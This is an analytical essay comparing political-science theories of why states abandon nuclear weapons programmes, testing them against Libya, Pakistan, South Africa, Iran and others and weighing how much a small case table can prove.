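In a master's thesis, *The Libyan Conversion in Three Acts*, Blakely (2010) examined why Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003 and not earlier. If American sanctions caused the reversal, the heavier American and UN sanctions of 1992 to 1999 should have caused one sooner. If the cause was fear of attack, Libya should have reversed course after its two largest cities were bombed in 1986. Blakely compared the 2003 decision with two earlier changes in Libyan policy: a sharp drop in military adventures and support for terrorism in 1987, and the surrender of the Lockerbie suspects in 1999. Libya had the same ruler and official ideology each time, so neither can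 explain the differences between the three changes.

Blakely found that American pressure worked best when it made an existing problem worse. By 1987, for instance, Libya had lost a war in Chad and the price of oil had collapsed. This would explain why the same sanctions can look useless in one decade and effective in another. It also makes sanctions hard to plan, because the country imposing them rarely controls the other problem.

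### Governments that rely on open trade

The political scientist Etel Solingen focuses on who governs the target state. In *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation*, Solingen (1995) distinguished liberalising ruling coalitions, which want foreign investment, loans and export markets, from inward-looking ones, which rely on state industry and on nationalist or religious movements. For inward-looking coalitions, a nuclear programme is a source of national myth.

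A liberalising government has more to lose if other countries shut it out. It may also have its own reason to shrink the nuclear establishment, which is part of a bloated state sector it is trying to cut. Argentina and Brazil spent billions of dollars on nuclear projects in the 1970s and made them early targets of cutbacks in the 1990s. Solingen counts Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan and South Africa as countries where liberalisers won the domestic argument and gave up the nuclear option. She notes that Egypt first proposed a Middle East free of nuclear weapons in 1974, the year President Anwar Sadat began opening the economy.

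Kunis (2015) reached a similar view in *Nonproliferation Sanctions* by comparing three states that built the bomb (North Korea, Pakistan and India) with Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Libya. Kunis concluded that sanctions work through domestic politics, and that their success depends on the type of regime, the structure of the economy and the ruling coalition.

In an interview about her later work, IGCC's *Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation* (2012), Solingen said that inward-looking autocracies break their nonproliferation commitments most often and so attract the most sanctions, but are also the best at shifting the burden onto their people. Yet she counted two and perhaps three successes among the four major cases since the 1990s, including Libya in 2003 and Iraq before the 2003 war.

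A success rate of 50 to 75 percent is far above Miller's 14 percent, but reclassifying one case would move it by 25 points. Including Iraq is also generous, since it disarmed after losing a war. If Solingen's count is right, it weakens her theory, because inward-looking governments then give way about half the time. Jentleson and Whytock make a related point about autocracies. Saddam Hussein's Iraq appears in six episodes from the 1990s in earlier case studies of coercive diplomacy, and it gave way in some but not others.

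Solingen allows two exceptions: a liberalising government may still want the bomb if an inward-looking neighbour is seeking one, or if the country already had one when the liberalisers took over. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, object that the first exception is too broad. South Korea had such a neighbour in the 2000s and did not restart its programme. They also find that the theory doesn't explain why some inward-looking regimes, such as North Korea's, built a bomb while others, such as Egypt's and Libya's, never did.

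### Threats, power and allies

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro think that security decides, provided one counts the security of the target's enemies and allies as well as its own. In their theory a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to build a bomb. It is willing if

security gained from the bomb > cost of the programme.

It has the opportunity if its enemies would rather live with its bomb than attack to prevent it:

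enemies' cost of a preventive attack > enemies' cost of facing a nuclear-armed state.

A weak state would gain the most from a bomb, but it is also the easiest to attack. A powerful ally's protection makes an attack riskier, but a fully reliable ally removes the reason to want a bomb. A state under serious threat can therefore get nuclear weapons only if it is strong compared with its enemies or has an ally that deters attack but does not cover all its security needs.

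Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and more than a dozen others had programmes with a military side but stopped. Debs and Monteiro argue that every state that acquired the bomb faced a serious threat, and that every weak state that did so also had a powerful ally.

Debs and Monteiro group sanctions with inspections and limits on supply as "sticks" whose force comes from the threat to abandon an ally. Such measures can stop a weak ally, which would be exposed to attack if its protector left. A strong ally could finish the bomb alone, so the protector has to offer it more protection instead. Debs and Monteiro also doubt that cutting off supplies changes many decisions, because a few bombs add so much to a state's safety that making them harder to build hardly reduces its desire for them.

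The difficulty is judging how reliable an ally is. By 1988 Taiwan faced a powerful enemy and the United States had ended its defence treaty, so Taiwan seemed to fit the second route to a bomb, yet it stopped its programme. Debs and Monteiro can reply that the United States still provided some protection it could withdraw, but then having an unreliable ally can explain both why a state builds a bomb and why it doesn't. South Africa poses a different problem, because Liberman thought its foreign enemies were remote even while it was building its arsenal.

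### Rewards backed by the threat of force

Rupal Mehta, another political scientist, focuses more on what the sanctioning state offers. Her 2019 book combines a statistical study of many countries with case studies of India, Iran and North Korea. She argues that states are most likely to reverse course when the United States offers rewards that let their leaders save face and threatens sanctions or worse if they continue. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), a summary of one of her talks, adds that sanctions and rewards matter most while force remains possible. In the compliance test, this strategy increases both the penalties for defiance and the benefits of compliance.

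Strategic Studies Quarterly's mostly admiring review of Mehta's book *Delaying Doomsday* raises two problems. Mehta's statistics record only whether sanctions existed, so a freeze on a few officials' bank accounts counts the same as a ban on a whole industry's trade. The book also does not examine whether the threat of attack helps make states want a bomb.

Petrovics found that weapons-seeking states went on to expand their enrichment or reprocessing plants 23 percent of the time in years when they faced an explicit military threat, compared with 14 percent in other years. They cut the plants back about 8 percent of the time in both cases. But there were only 26 years with such a threat, and only six of them led to expansions.

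In the same data, cutbacks followed some rewards more often than others. They followed 14 percent of the years in which a state had a limited defence agreement, such as a promise of non-aggression, and 6 percent of the years without one. But they followed only 6 percent of the years in which a state received foreign aid, compared with 9 percent of the years in which it did not. Petrovics suspects that aid gives a government money without making it feel safer, which would fit Pakistan in the 1980s.

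This does not refute Mehta, because she claims that threats and rewards work well in combination, while Petrovics estimated the effect of each policy separately. But the threat of force does not guarantee success. Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, cited by Jentleson and Whytock, put the success rate of American coercive diplomacy at 32 percent across a set of case studies.

### The cases that tell the theories apart

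The widely cited cases of South Korea and Taiwan do little to help choose between the theories, because each theory fits both cases. Both states depended on exports, both were weak allies that feared abandonment, and both kept valuable American support by ending their weapons programs.

Solingen's theory and the security theory make different predictions for Pakistan. In July 1991 the government of Nawaz Sharif, who favoured free markets and foreign investment, expressed interest in signing the NPT without India if the United States restored the aid it had cut off. Two years later Moeen Qureshi, a former World Bank vice-president serving as interim prime minister, tried to freeze nuclear work. Solingen reports both episodes, which fit her theory's predictions. But in May 1998 Sharif, who was prime minister again, ordered Pakistan's nuclear tests about two weeks after India's. Solingen's exception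 for states with dangerous neighbours would cover this, but then security would explain the hardest case.

Libya was weak and had no protector throughout its nuclear programme, so the security theory can explain why it never got a bomb but not why it gave up the programme in 2003. Solingen can explain that decision by Qaddafi's choice in 1998 of foreign investment over defiance, and Mehta can explain it by a reward backed by the threat of war.

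How much that threat mattered is still disputed. The National Interest's *What Ends Nuclear Weapons Programs*, by a participant in the first American talks with Libya in 1999, credits the Iraq war with a final nudge at most. It also argues that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor backfired, because Iraq was far closer to a bomb ten years later.

South Africa fits Mehta's theory least well, because nobody was threatening to attack it over its nuclear weapons and the reward for giving up the weapons alone was small. The case cannot show which of the other two theories is right, because the threat from Angola faded only nine months before a president who wanted to rejoin the world economy took office.

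Iran is the case that best supports Mehta. It faced a possible attack throughout, but it accepted the cap while the United States offered sanctions relief and broke it after the United States withdrew that relief. Under Solingen's theory, Rouhani's government should have been open to a deal in both periods, although the supreme leader made the final decisions. The war of 2026 fits Mehta's argument less well, because the June memorandum combined very large rewards with real force and still collapsed within weeks. Iran is weaker than its enemies and has no ally willing to fight for it, and it still has no known bomb, as Debs and Monteiro would predict.

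The theories explain different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The security theory best explains which states end up with nuclear weapons. It explains much less about when a government will seek to give up its weapons program, or on what terms, and Solingen and Mehta are more useful on those questions.

### Does any state give up what it holds vital?

Skeptics of sanctions often say that no state gives up something it considers vital. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, came close to this view when he wrote that in half a century nobody had managed to prevent other countries from going nuclear "if they were determined to do so" (quoted in Debs and Monteiro).

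It is hard to tell which states were determined to build the bomb. If we judge by whether they built it, no case could count against the rule that determined states hold out. In 1975 almost any observer would have said that South Korea, facing North Korea with fewer American troops than before, had a vital interest in its own deterrent. It gave up its programme all the same. One can rescue the rule by adding that South Korea did not consider the bomb vital, but the only evidence for that is that it gave up the programme.

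The rule also treats the value of a nuclear weapon as fixed, though it may depend on what other arms a state can get. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who said that Pakistanis would eat grass to get a bomb, also said in 1974 that if Pakistan had the conventional arms it needed, "we would not hazard our economic future" on a nuclear programme. He may have been bargaining for those arms, but he had still named a substitute for the bomb in advance, which no one would guess from his remark about grass.

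To avoid the circle, one has to judge how much a state values a weapon before knowing what it will do. Four signs are visible early enough:

- Whether an enemy could overrun the country, and whether an ally would prevent it. Monteiro and Debs find that only very powerful states, and weak ones without firm guarantees, decide that the bomb is essential to their security.
- What the government has already paid. Pakistan went without most American aid for years, whereas South Africa spent only about $200 million on its whole programme.
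- What it has offered to trade. Libya offered its weapons programmes at the first meeting in 1999. North Korea offered the plants at Yongbyon in 2019, but never its warheads.
- Who would lose if the programme ended. Scott Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, argued that security alone is a dangerously inadequate explanation, because these programmes also serve narrower interests. A bomb may be vital to the officials who build it without being vital to the country, and a new leader can then drop it.

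By these signs, the bomb was vital to Pakistan in May 1998 but no longer vital to South Africa by early 1989 or to Libya in 1999. India in 1998 falls in between.

These signs were easy to choose with the outcomes already known, so their fit with past cases is weak support. Iran is a fairer test because its case is still open. Its enemies have bombed it repeatedly, no ally has come to its defence, and it has endured two decades of sanctions. The signs suggest that Iran will keep some route to a bomb unless someone offers it protection from attack as well as sanctions relief.

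### How much nine rows can prove

The table has nine rows and covers seven conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the table could include at most nine. To isolate one condition, a researcher needs two cases that are alike in every other respect. The closest pair is Iran before and after 2018, but the coalition, the demand and the credibility of relief all changed between those periods.

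With so few rows, a meaningless condition can easily look important. If someone filled in a column by tossing a coin for each row, it would have a 9 percent chance (46 in 512) of matching at least seven of the nine outcomes. With seven such columns, the chance that at least one would do so is 48 percent. Credible relief matched eight rows. The chance of matching at least eight by luck is 2 percent for one random column and 13 percent for at least one of seven.

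The rows are not independent either. Pakistan tested because India had, and North Korea cites Libya when it refuses to disarm. States that never started a programme because they feared sanctions are missing, which is the selection effect Miller describes. Petrovics counts each year in each state separately, which produces hundreds of observations, but they come from at most 32 states, and North Korea's situation changes little from one year to the next.

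The most serious limit is that the table contains no case in which economic sanctions alone, aimed at a nuclear programme, got a state to give it up or accept a cap. In four of the five rows where the target gave way, it also faced a military threat or the loss of its protector. The fifth is South Africa, where the heaviest sanctions were about apartheid. This doesn't prove that sanctions alone can't work. Governments have rarely relied on them alone in a case they cared about, so we can't tell from the record what they would have achieved without the threats.

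Evidence from inside governments, like Saddam Hussein's recordings, would do more to explain why states gave up or held out than a tenth case would. Comparable records from Iran and North Korea, where the effect of sanctions matters most today, are closed.
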